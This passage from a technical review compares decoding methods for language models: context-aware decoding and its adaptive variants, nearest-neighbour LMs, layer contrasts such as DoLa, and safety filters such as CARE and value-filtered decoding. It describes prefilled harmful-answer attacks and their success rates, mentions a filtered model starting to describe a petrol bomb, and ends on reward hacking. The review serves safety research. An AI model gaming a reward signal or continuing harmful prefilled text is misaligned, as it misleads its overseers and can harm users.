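| With the document | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The document tripled the probability of "Three" but did not make it the most likely token. CAD amplifies that shift enough to put "Three" first. If the document changes no probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every token and α has no effect.

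Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. On news summaries by LLaMA-30B, CAD raised an automatic score of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. The test for contradictions was NQ-Swap, which takes real questions with supporting documents and replaces the right answer in each document with a random name. The model scores a point for giving the replacement. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. With the original documents, its score for correct answers also rose, from 23.8 to 34.0.

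NQ-Swap measures contextual faithfulness, so a model that does well on it reliably repeats what a document says, even when it is false. That is useful when the document is newer than the model, the case the test was meant to imitate. Shi and colleagues also tested CAD on models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and found that its gains on the contradiction tests grew with model size. They suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training.

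### Matching the strength to the disagreement

A fixed α can push an irrelevant token above the right answer when the document and the model already agree. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.95 with or without the document, but the document raises an irrelevant token from 0.0002 to 0.02. With α = 1, the irrelevant token's probability is multiplied by 100, giving 2.0 before rescaling, while the right answer stays near 0.93. A plausibility mask would remove the irrelevant token, but CAD's formula doesn't include one.

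Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *AdaCAD* that CAD changes the probabilities by roughly the same amount whether or not there is a conflict. Their method recalculates α at every token as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' distributions, which is the mean of each distribution's KL divergence from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

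In the example with the irrelevant token, the divergence is about 0.01, so the probabilities barely change. In the World Cup example it is 0.08, which gives "Three" a probability of 0.48 and "Two" 0.47. AdaCAD thus adjusts the probabilities much less than CAD does, and sometimes only just enough to work. For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, because the first few words are usually generic and the two runs hardly differ on them.

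COIECD, another adaptive method, uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to separate tokens that signal a conflict from those that don't. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which one group starts from the probabilities with the document, the other starts from those without it, and both get the same contrast. At α = 1, adding the contrast to the no-document score gives the ordinary with-document score, so each token gets either that score or its full CAD score.

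Wang and colleagues compared the methods on six question-answering tests. Some of their results for Llama 3 8B are below, in per cent. The unadjusted model was also given the documents.

| Method | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 47.8 | 85.7 | 51.4 | 60.4 |
| CAD | 77.9 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 49.1 |
| COIECD | 51.2 | 83.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 82.5 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

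CAD scores highest by a wide margin on the altered documents in NQ-Swap, but on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it loses more than half of the model's correct answers. AdaCAD has the best average, but its lead over the unadjusted model comes entirely from NQ-Swap. On the other five tests, the unadjusted model averages 62.9 and AdaCAD 62.6. For this model, AdaCAD's main benefit is avoiding most of CAD's losses.

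### Looking up similar passages

A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, draws on a whole library instead of one document. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Before use, they ran the model over a large collection of text. At each position they stored the model's internal vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, together with the token that came next. During generation, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and turns their next tokens into a distribution, in which closer matches count for more. It then averages:

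q(token) = (1 − w) p(token) + w p_near(token)

Suppose a model has written "*On the Origin of Species* is by" and gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.6 and "Charles" 0.4. If the neighbours give "Charles" 0.9 and "Alfred" 0.1, then mixing in their probabilities with weight w = 0.25 gives "Charles" 0.525 and "Alfred" 0.475.

Like any mixture, this can raise the probability of a rare name to which the base model gave almost none, but at w = 0.25 a wrong token keeps at least three quarters of its base-model probability.

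The method clearly improved the prediction of unseen Wikipedia text. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, from 2023, found that only a minority of tokens were predicted better, and most were predicted slightly worse. It also found that the method's generated text was no better than the base model's. One likely reason is that the longer a model writes, the less its text resembles anything in the store, so the neighbours become less relevant. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, from 2024, found that kNN-LMs do well when a task needs recall and poorly when it needs several facts combined, even if the lookup returns the right passages. Suppose one passage names a book's author and another gives that author's birthplace. A question about where the book's author was born needs both facts, but the store only records which token followed each passage.

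### SFAD: a small model that follows the document

CAD and its variants run the full model twice per token. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) replaces the second run with a small model that also speeds up generation. It resembles Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding but uses a different measure of disagreement to decide when to intervene. In the main tests, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters guided one with 14 billion.

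The small model first learns to follow documents. It trains on about 36,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that is faithful to the document and one that is not. To make half of them, Chen and colleagues split answers into single facts and corrupted one by swapping a name, changing a number or reversing a relation. In an example from a news story about the footballer Yoshinori Muto, the corrupted answer replaces Keio University, where Muto graduated, with Vitesse Arnhem, a football club mentioned in the same story. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the faithful answer.

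During generation, SFAD makes four calculations for each token:

1. The small model's confidence is κ = (1 − H / log V)², where H is the entropy of its probabilities and V is the size of the vocabulary.
2. The friction F is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models, multiplied by κ. Confident disagreement gives a high value.
3. The gate g = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(F − 0.5))) rises from near 0 to near 1 as F passes 0.5, and b sets how sharply.
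4. If F is at least 0.5, the correction adds g × max(0, z_small − z_large) to the large model's logit, for every token that has at least a tenth of the small model's highest probability.

If F is below 0.5, the system skips the correction and uses ordinary speculative sampling. In one answer that Chen and colleagues analyse, the models diverged by 0.89 at a false statement and κ was 0.97, so F was 0.86 and the system applied the correction. At some points where the models differed only in harmless wording, the divergence was between 0.52 and 0.58, but κ was only about 0.3, so F stayed below 0.2.

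The correction can raise logits but never lower them. Suppose the large model gives "Two" a logit of 5 and "Three" a logit of 4, while the small model gives them 2 and 7, and g is 0.9. "Two" stays at 5 and "Three" rises to 6.7, so the probability of "Three" goes from 0.27 to 0.85. A weighted average of the two models' logits would also have lowered "Two". On PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things, the one-way correction scored 86.4 per cent and the weighted average scored 81.4 per cent.

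The formulas look fragile in two ways. First, the confidence score hardly falls when the small model splits its probability between two answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even split between two names still gives κ = 0.89, because the formula compares the entropy with that of a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Second, the correction compares raw logits from two models. Subtracting 3 from all of the small model's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged, but it would completely cancel the correction in the World Cup example. Models from one family may produce logits on a similar scale, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Comparing log-probabilities instead of raw logits would avoid the problem.

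Chen and colleagues report these results for Qwen3-14B. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give AlignScore ratings, an automatic measure of how well a summary agrees with its source.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | XSum summaries | TofuEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 53.9 | 41.8 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 59.8 |
| CAD | 41.4 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
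| AdaCAD | 82.1 | 45.6 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| COIECD | 83.1 | 45.6 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| SFAD | 85.1 | 52.2 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 87.5 |

CAD lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 12 points and raised the XSum score by 11. Strongly favouring the document helps throughout a summary, because a summary should contain only what is in the document. It does harm when the model would already give the same answer as the document, which is often the case with trivia questions.

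The size of the other gains on TriviaQA is harder to explain. AdaCAD scores 28 points above the unadjusted model here, but Wang and colleagues found it slightly below the unadjusted model on the same test with both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The unadjusted Qwen model may have been tested under different conditions, for example without the document. Chen and colleagues also compare SFAD with Llama-3.1-70B, but the three question-answering scores they give for it match, to within 0.01, those Wang and colleagues published for the older Llama 3 70B. This weakens the claim that SFAD approaches the performance of a model five times the size.

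SFAD seems to save time, though the amount varies. It took 18 per cent less time than the unadjusted model on the question-answering tests, and ran 2.48 times as fast on 200 questions about conflicting information. School mathematics scores hardly changed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the faithfulness score on the 200 questions from 85.2 to 62.4.

### When the document is wrong

Jiang and colleagues show how strongly a false document can mislead these methods by writing CAD and its relatives as one formula:

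q(token) ∝ p(token | question)^(1−t) × p(token | document, question)^t

At t = 0 the document has no influence, at t = 1 it has its ordinary influence, and CAD uses t = 1 + α. For any two tokens, the log of their probability ratio is linear in t.

In the earlier example, a document credits *On the Origin of Species* to Wallace. If the model's odds are 9 to 1 for "Charles" over "Alfred" without the document and 3 to 1 for "Alfred" with it, ordinary decoding with the document gives "Charles" a probability of 0.25. CAD with α = 1 raises the odds for "Alfred" to 81 to 1, so "Charles" falls to 0.01. Setting t to 0.5, halfway between leaving the document out and using it normally, gives "Charles" 0.63.

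Now suppose the model is wrong instead, with the same ratios reversed. CAD gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, while t = 0.5 leaves the wrong answer ahead at 0.63. No single value of t works in both cases. The contrast can also affect the answer's length, because it adjusts the token that ends an answer like any other. If the document makes stopping slightly more likely, a strong contrast can cut the answer short.

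To measure how often false documents mislead models, Jiang and colleagues first asked each model the same question in three forms without a document, to find out which facts it reliably got right. They then attached false documents to those questions. With existing contrastive methods, models from four families kept the right answer less than 6 per cent of the time. Their own method raised this to only 16 to 33 per cent. It compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document, then strengthens the document's influence if the model is more confident with it and weakens it otherwise. A planted passage that states a falsehood plainly could make the model very confident, and the method would then strengthen the error.

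A document can lead a model to a wrong answer without containing anything false. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a passage, the model gave the correct date, 1 January 1979. With a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978", and using CAD or AdaCAD produced the same answer. In another case, the passage named Michael Gambon as the actor who took over the role of Dumbledore. The model answered correctly with and without the passage, but both contrastive methods changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor Gambon replaced.

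Misleading passages also cause errors in stronger models. Tao and Agrawal ran two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models without contrastive decoding, and both lost some correct answers when given such passages. OpenAI doesn't provide the token scores that contrastive decoding needs, so nobody outside the company could test whether it makes the problem worse.

At each token, the paper's own method chooses between the predictions made with and without the document. It keeps the no-document prediction if the two are similar and that prediction is confident. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the document, and it applies contrast only if that prediction is not confident, which happened for 1 to 2 per cent of tokens. Removing contrast barely changed the results. On a sample of 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B got 50 right without the passage, 29 with it and 31 with the method. On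 100 questions with helpful passages, the figures were 8, 64 and 62. The method keeps most of the benefit of a helpful passage but, on this sample, recovers little of the accuracy lost to a misleading one.

### Comparing layers inside the model

When no document is available, some methods look for a factuality signal inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in many 7-billion-parameter models, and each layer updates the model's internal vectors. Normally the model calculates logits only from the last layer's output. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's output, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

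DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the last layer as the better model in a contrast and an earlier layer as the worse one. They reasoned that models add factual knowledge in the later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability on the way up than a merely familiar one. At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer with the greatest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last and scores each plausible token by

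log p_last(token) − log p_early(token)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. The last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40, while an early layer gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the early layer's gives 1.7 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.83. But if the early layer gives every token the same probability, the division and rescaling leave the last layer's probabilities unchanged.

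Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The multiple-choice version scores each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. MC1 is the proportion of questions on which the one correct option scores highest, and MC2 is the share of probability on all correct options when there are several. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, DoLa raised MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32 and MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64.

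### The test on ten models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They searched for the best range of layers and mask setting for each model. These are the MC1 scores.

| Model | Unadjusted | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
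| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved, and they are among the weakest models in the table. An appendix gives different figures for a few models, including a small gain for Qwen 2 7B, but the pattern is the same. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a news story, Llama 1 gained 5 points, no other model gained more than 1, and Pythia lost 3. Even Llama 1 improved on MC1 only when the plausibility mask was switched off. At the setting Chuang and colleagues used, it scored 0.25, slightly below the unadjusted model.

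Da Silva and colleagues also found a fault in the original scoring. DoLa's scores are differences between log-probabilities, and they need a softmax to become probabilities again. The original evaluation skipped the softmax and added up the raw differences. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower an option's total, but the raw differences turned out to be positive, so each extra token raised it. This gave long options an advantage, and the longest option is the right answer on many TruthfulQA questions.

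They confirmed this with a control that uses no layer contrast. They shifted the last layer's logits to make them all positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. None of this changes the model's probabilities, so a sound test should give the same score. Instead, MC1 for Llama 1 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, the same as with DoLa. It also rose from 0.29 to 0.34 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.32 to 0.36 for Mistral, two models that DoLa had barely affected.

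With the fault corrected, DoLa still improved Llama 1's scores, but by much less than the original results suggested. The MC1 gain stayed the same, while the MC2 gain fell by about half, from 0.21 to 0.11.

The strongest evidence against the method challenges its underlying assumption. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Both stayed close to zero through most of them, then rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer that gives both answers almost no probability can't help separate them. In OLMo, whose developers published versions from different points in training, this pattern appeared early, by 100 billion tokens.

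### Better contrasts within one model

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they measured the entropy of the early-layer predictions that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average was 11.75, close to the maximum of 11.76 for that model's vocabulary, so the predictions were almost uniform. The full model's entropy was 1.37. On average, the early-layer and full-model predictions shared fewer than one of their 25 most likely tokens. DoLa's selection rule makes such early-layer predictions likely, because it picks the layer that differs most from the last, which is often the one that has made the least progress towards an answer.

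Their method, PruneCD, skips a few middle layers and runs the rest, including the last ones, which sharpen the prediction. The resulting damaged model still makes specific guesses. Its entropy was 2.27, and it shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. To choose which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and picked those whose removal lowered the TruthfulQA score most. Running both versions together slowed generation by only about 6 per cent.

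The share of the 8-billion-parameter model's written TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 37 to 79 per cent. Most of that came from informativeness, which rose from 42 to 85 per cent, while truthfulness rose from 89 to 93. An evasive reply counts as true but uninformative, so the main change was that the model answered more questions. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which require specific facts, accuracy rose by only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Accuracy on school mathematics rose more, from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent, which suggests that the contrast sharpens the model's predictions in general rather than picking out facts.

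*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also contrasts a model with a damaged version of itself. It leaves every layer in place but blocks attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, for punctuation in the early layers and for content words in the middle ones. When asked for the most popular sport in Japan, the intact model produced "Baseball" and the damaged one "Sumo". Subtracting the damaged model's scores lowers the score for "Sumo". Some methods for image-reading models similarly subtract the predictions made from a distorted picture.

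SLED, a 2024 method from researchers at Duke University and Google, uses early layers as DoLa does, but many of them at once. It compares the logits from each early layer with those from the last layer, uses the differences to estimate which tokens the model was moving towards, and shifts the final logits a small step in that direction. Its developers reported better factual accuracy than with DoLa. The method still depends on early layers that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and evidence from the ten-model test and PruneCD suggests that many don't.

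*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logit over the later layers and uses the line's value at an imaginary layer beyond the last, rather than subtracting an early layer's logits. Its comparison includes a control that most others lack, the unadjusted model with only the plausibility mask. These are the TriviaQA scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
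|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 39.1 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Mask only | 44.1 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| DoLa, early layers | 41.9 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DoLa, late layers | 33.6 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| DeLTa | 44.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 |

The mask alone does as well as DeLTa or better, and beats DoLa every time. Results on Natural Questions follow the same pattern. A mask never removes the most likely token, so it can't change the output of greedy decoding. The unadjusted models must therefore have been sampling tokens, and the gain came from removing unlikely ones, as ordinary truncation does. DeLTa does improve on the mask in tests of reasoning. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 per cent with the mask and 72.1 per cent with DeLTa. As He and colleagues implemented it, DeLTa took five times as long to generate each token on that model.

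*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) picks DoLa's early layer by comparing attention patterns. On Llama 1 7B, one version of the method raised MC2 to 62.8 per cent, compared with 56.5 for DoLa and 40.4 for the unadjusted model. But the paper follows DoLa's original evaluation protocol, so its scores may include the same advantage for long options. The Mistral 7B results suggest that they do. DoLa and all three new versions raised MC1 from 30.8 to about 35 per cent, with almost no difference between them, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no gain on that model once they normalised the scores.

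### Facts that are missing from the model

A layer contrast helped in the Washington example because the last layer already gave "Olympia" a probability of 0.40. All the layers' predictions come from the same weights, so comparing them can't reveal that Argentina won in 2022 to a model whose training data ended in 2021. The comparison also can't distinguish a fact from a misconception the model learned equally well. If most of the training text had called Seattle the capital, "Seattle" would probably have gained the most in the later layers, and the contrast would have made the error more likely. These methods suit cases where the model ranks the right answer slightly too low, which is consistent with their small gains on trivia.

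A document can supply facts that the model's weights lack, such as yesterday's news, an obscure date or a company's private records. The difference between the two runs then contains both the new information and any mistakes in the document. Stored text can also add facts, but only if it includes a passage similar to the one being written, followed by the answer. For a question about a drug's dose, an operator with a current, trusted reference should therefore use a document signal, but one with only unvetted web pages would have to check them before raising α.

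## Setting the strength and deciding when to step in

Raising α gives a document more influence whether or not it is right, and raising the strength of any other signal does the same for that signal. An operator can apply a signal in three ways. A fixed strength uses the same λ at every token. A gate applies the signal only at tokens that meet some condition and leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged elsewhere. A hard threshold removes every token that scores too low and keeps the ratios among the remaining tokens' probabilities.

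In the neighbour example, the signal is the classifier's probability that the text is polite: 0.1 for "stupid", 0.9 for "friendly" and 0.8 for "tall". Suppose the model later reaches "She works as a", and the classifier gives "teacher" 0.90, "plumber" 0.97 and "nurse" 0.98. All three words are harmless, and the small differences between their scores are classifier errors.

| Rule | stupid, friendly, tall | teacher, plumber, nurse |
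|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Fixed strength, λ = 10 | 0.00, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Gate, then λ = 10 | 0.00, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

The gate in the table opens when the average chance, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is below 0.5. The average is 0.36 at the first step, so the gate opens, and 0.93 at the second, so it stays closed. At the second step, the fixed strength makes "plumber" as likely as "teacher" for no good reason, and a long answer contains hundreds of similarly harmless steps.

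A gate can also set the value of λ. Einbinder and colleagues show that the distribution closest to the base model, among those whose average value is at least some target, is a reweighting with a different λ at each step. λ is zero wherever the base model already meets the target. With a target of 0.6, λ would be 1.65 at the first step above and zero at the second.

### What too much strength does

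In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study to measure the drawbacks of a fixed strength. They took the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and subtracted α times the logits of an uncensored version instructed to obey any command. The questions came from BeaverTails, a safety test set. A classifier flagged harmful answers, and GPT-4o rated quality by comparing each answer with one it had written itself.

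As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28 to 6.55 per cent, but the quality score on questions that the model had already answered safely fell from 64.5 to almost 0. This makes the safety gain hard to interpret, because garbled answers are seldom harmful.

Part of the damage probably comes from the formula. Most contrastive methods add a multiple of the difference between two models, so nothing changes where the models agree. Hu and colleagues instead subtract α times the second model's logits from the first's. If both models have the same logits z, the result is (1 − α)z, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α). The temperature is then 2 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.75, and at α = 1 every token becomes equally likely. Two versions of one model agree mostly on harmless questions, so this formula does the most damage on questions that need no adjustment.

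Other methods also have a best strength, beyond which results get worse. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a small model guides a larger one towards answers that people prefer. Performance rose as the strength went from 0.2 to 0.8, peaked at 61.0 per cent, and then fell. The answers became less varied as the strength increased, and the decline was faster above 0.8.

The best strength also depends on the task. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) uses a contrast to improve accuracy, not safety. On multiple-choice questions, a wide range of strengths helped, and about 0.5 worked best. When the model wrote its answers, only strengths between 0.2 and 0.3 worked well, because each altered token becomes part of the input for the next. A strength tuned on multiple-choice questions may therefore be too high for ordinary writing.

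### Acting only at some tokens

Gates differ in what they measure. SFAD steps in when a small model is confident and disagrees with the large one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) applies a value function only at tokens that strongly affect the answer, on the reasoning that most tokens have little effect. The looped-transformer method applies its full strength only when the gap between the two most likely tokens is small. This kept accuracy above the unadjusted model's at maximum strengths of 0.5 to 1.0, where a fixed strength adjusted too far.

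In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) open the gate when the base model's entropy is high. Their method then inserts a token chosen with the help of a reward model, drafts a few continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward. The method doesn't reweight token probabilities, but their test shows how often a gate needs to open. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests, each followed by the beginning of a harmful answer.

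| Entropy threshold | Inserted tokens, % of all tokens | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 30 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 38 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 38 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 removed 40 per cent of the insertions and let only one more attack succeed. Raising it further let many more succeed. On the full set of harmful requests, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded without the method. The model refused 3.6 per cent of harmless questions with the method and 6.0 per cent without it.

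For safety, a gate that measures predicted or actual harm is better than one that measures uncertainty, because a model can be confident in harmful text. If the base model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.95, its entropy is low and the gap to the next token is wide, so neither an entropy gate nor a gap gate would open. A jailbroken model may assign equally high probabilities to harmful text.

### Going back and rewriting

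CARE waits until a classifier finds harmful text, then deletes the latest tokens and replaces them. In the main experiments, the system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. After every 20 new tokens, the classifier checks the question and the whole answer so far. If it flags the text, the system discards the 40 tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and writes a replacement using an intervention. It tries up to five times.

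This removes a harmful opening instead of making the model continue from it, which matters because models recover poorly once a harmful answer has begun. These are the BeaverTails results:

| Method | Harmful answers, % | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every token, α = 1 | 6.55 | 0.01 |
| Rewriting with no adjustment | 10.06 | 58.34 |
| Rewriting with contrast, α = 1 | 4.57 | 49.63 |
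| Rewriting after self-criticism | 4.53 | 55.95 |

Using the contrast only for rewriting preserved most of the quality. The last method leaves the logits unchanged and has the model write a short criticism of its own answer, starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continue from there. Inserting that phrase without asking for a criticism reduced harmful answers to 6.09 per cent.

The comparison gives rewriting an advantage, because the classifier that triggers it also counts the harmful answers. Always-on contrast ran without that classifier. Harmful text that the classifier misses is neither rewritten nor counted, so the true rates could be higher. If all five rewriting attempts fail, the system lets the answer continue. Hu and colleagues suggest that refusing might be better.

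Rewriting also delays the answer. With self-criticism, users waited for 57 tokens on average, including the 40 that the system always holds back. A longer buffer cut harmful answers to about 1 per cent, but it meant about 120 tokens of waiting and somewhat lower quality. With a 20-token buffer, adding more attempts stopped reducing harmful answers at around 4.5 per cent. A version that needs less computation rewrites once and then keeps the contrast on for the rest of the answer without further checks. At α = 1, 3.54 per cent of its answers were harmful, fewer than with the full version, but its quality score was 45.41.

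### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues put the threshold on a value function V, here the chance of a safe ending. Their rule keeps a token only if V is at least c after adding it, and rescales the remaining probabilities. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the algorithm samples instead:

1. Draw a token from the base model's probabilities.
2. Estimate V with that token added. If V is at least c, keep the token.
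3. Otherwise, draw 39 more tokens and keep the first that passes.
4. If none of the 40 passes, keep the one with the highest V.

A token that passes is an exact draw from the masked distribution, because discarding the tokens that fail doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. The fallback in step 4 can let through a token below the threshold. The estimate of V comes from a small three-layer network that takes the base model's internal vector as input. The network was trained on 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, with one label per complete answer.

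If V were exact, any threshold above zero would in theory produce only safe answers, provided the starting value met it. A partial answer's value is the average of the values one token later, so at least one next token always has a value at least as high as the current one. A finished unsafe answer has a value of zero, which is below the threshold. The choice of threshold would then affect only how early the filter steps in and how many safe answers it changes.

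### How many safe answers the filter changes

Some answers look dangerous halfway through but end safely. The filter changes such an answer if V drops below c at any point. Let p be the base model's chance of answering a prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers the filter changes is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where the average is over safe answers. Their proof uses Ville's inequality, a result about fair games, but a simple count gives the same limit. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers to prompts that are all safe 90 per cent of the time, so 900 answers are safe and 100 are unsafe. With c = 0.1, an answer that falls below the threshold has less than a 10 per cent chance of ending safely. For every safe answer the filter catches, it must therefore catch at least 9 unsafe ones on average. Only 100 are unsafe, so it can catch about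 11 safe answers, or 1.2 per cent of the 900. With c = 0.5, the ratio is one to one, so the limit is 100 safe answers, or 11 per cent.

For a mixture of prompts, the average equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones, so the limit is weaker for models that are often unsafe. If half of all answers are unsafe, c = 0.5 gives a limit of 100 per cent, which rules out nothing.

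The count assumes that answers with a value below 0.1 end safely less than 10 per cent of the time, which may not be true when the value is an estimate. If the network gave values of 0.05 to answers that ended safely half the time, the filter could catch 100 safe answers instead of 11. In tests on three datasets, the estimated values differed from the observed rates by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

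Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c from data, using conformal risk control. They take base-model answers already labelled safe and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest c that leaves no more than a permitted share of these values below it, with a small allowance for chance. With 860 safe answers and a permitted share of 5 per cent, at most 42 may fall below c. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, as long as new prompts and answers resemble those used to set the threshold, but a poor estimate leads to a lower threshold and so to less protection.

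### What the filter achieved

The main tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the share of harmless answers rose from 0.84 to 0.935, while controlled decoding reached 0.905. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share rose from 0.76 to 0.935, while controlled decoding reached 0.795.

The settings explain much of the second gap. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's setting allowed it to change 85 per cent of safe answers, and it left only 12 per cent of all answers unchanged. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths tested. Since V lies between 0 and 1, this strength can't change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by more than 22 per cent at any step. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to match an estimated safety target, not to compare each method at its best. On HH-RLHF, the standard errors were about 0.02, so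 the smaller lead there could be due to chance.

Results across several settings are more informative. These are percentages for HH-RLHF:

| Permitted changes to safe answers | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | Used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 4.5 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 9.5 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 68.0 |

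With the strictest limit on changes, the filter changed 17 per cent of the answers but did not improve safety. Safe answers can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have intervened in most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. A filter with a low threshold acts only when an answer is already likely to be unsafe, and by then the model may still produce the same content in another way. The most permissive setting was no safer than the next most permissive one, and needed the fallback in most answers.

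Filtering made some answers safer and others less safe. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model began to describe how to plan a heist, while the filtered model wrote about jewellery appraisal. When asked about petrol bombs, the base model declined, but the filtered model began to describe one.

Across all settings, the filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of controlled decoding, ARGS and another reward-guided method. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as those methods, and sometimes better. Part of the drop in helpfulness in the table is harmless, because the judge counted any refusal as unhelpful, even a refusal to help with a crime.

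The weakest part of the evidence is that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the training data and judged the results. If it mislabels some kind of harmful answer as safe, training makes the filter allow such answers and the test counts them as successes. The researchers agreed with the model's judgements on 256 of 280 answers. They disagreed on the other 8.6 per cent, which is more than the 6.5 per cent of answers that remained harmful.

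### When a higher score means a worse answer

Any signal is an imperfect measure of what the operator wants. A mild push towards high scores usually improves the answers, but a stronger push increasingly favours answers whose scores are too high for their quality. The measured score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

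Lin and Zhang picked the highest-reward answer out of N on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. As they raised N from 2 to 48, the reward kept increasing, but accuracy rose at first and then declined.

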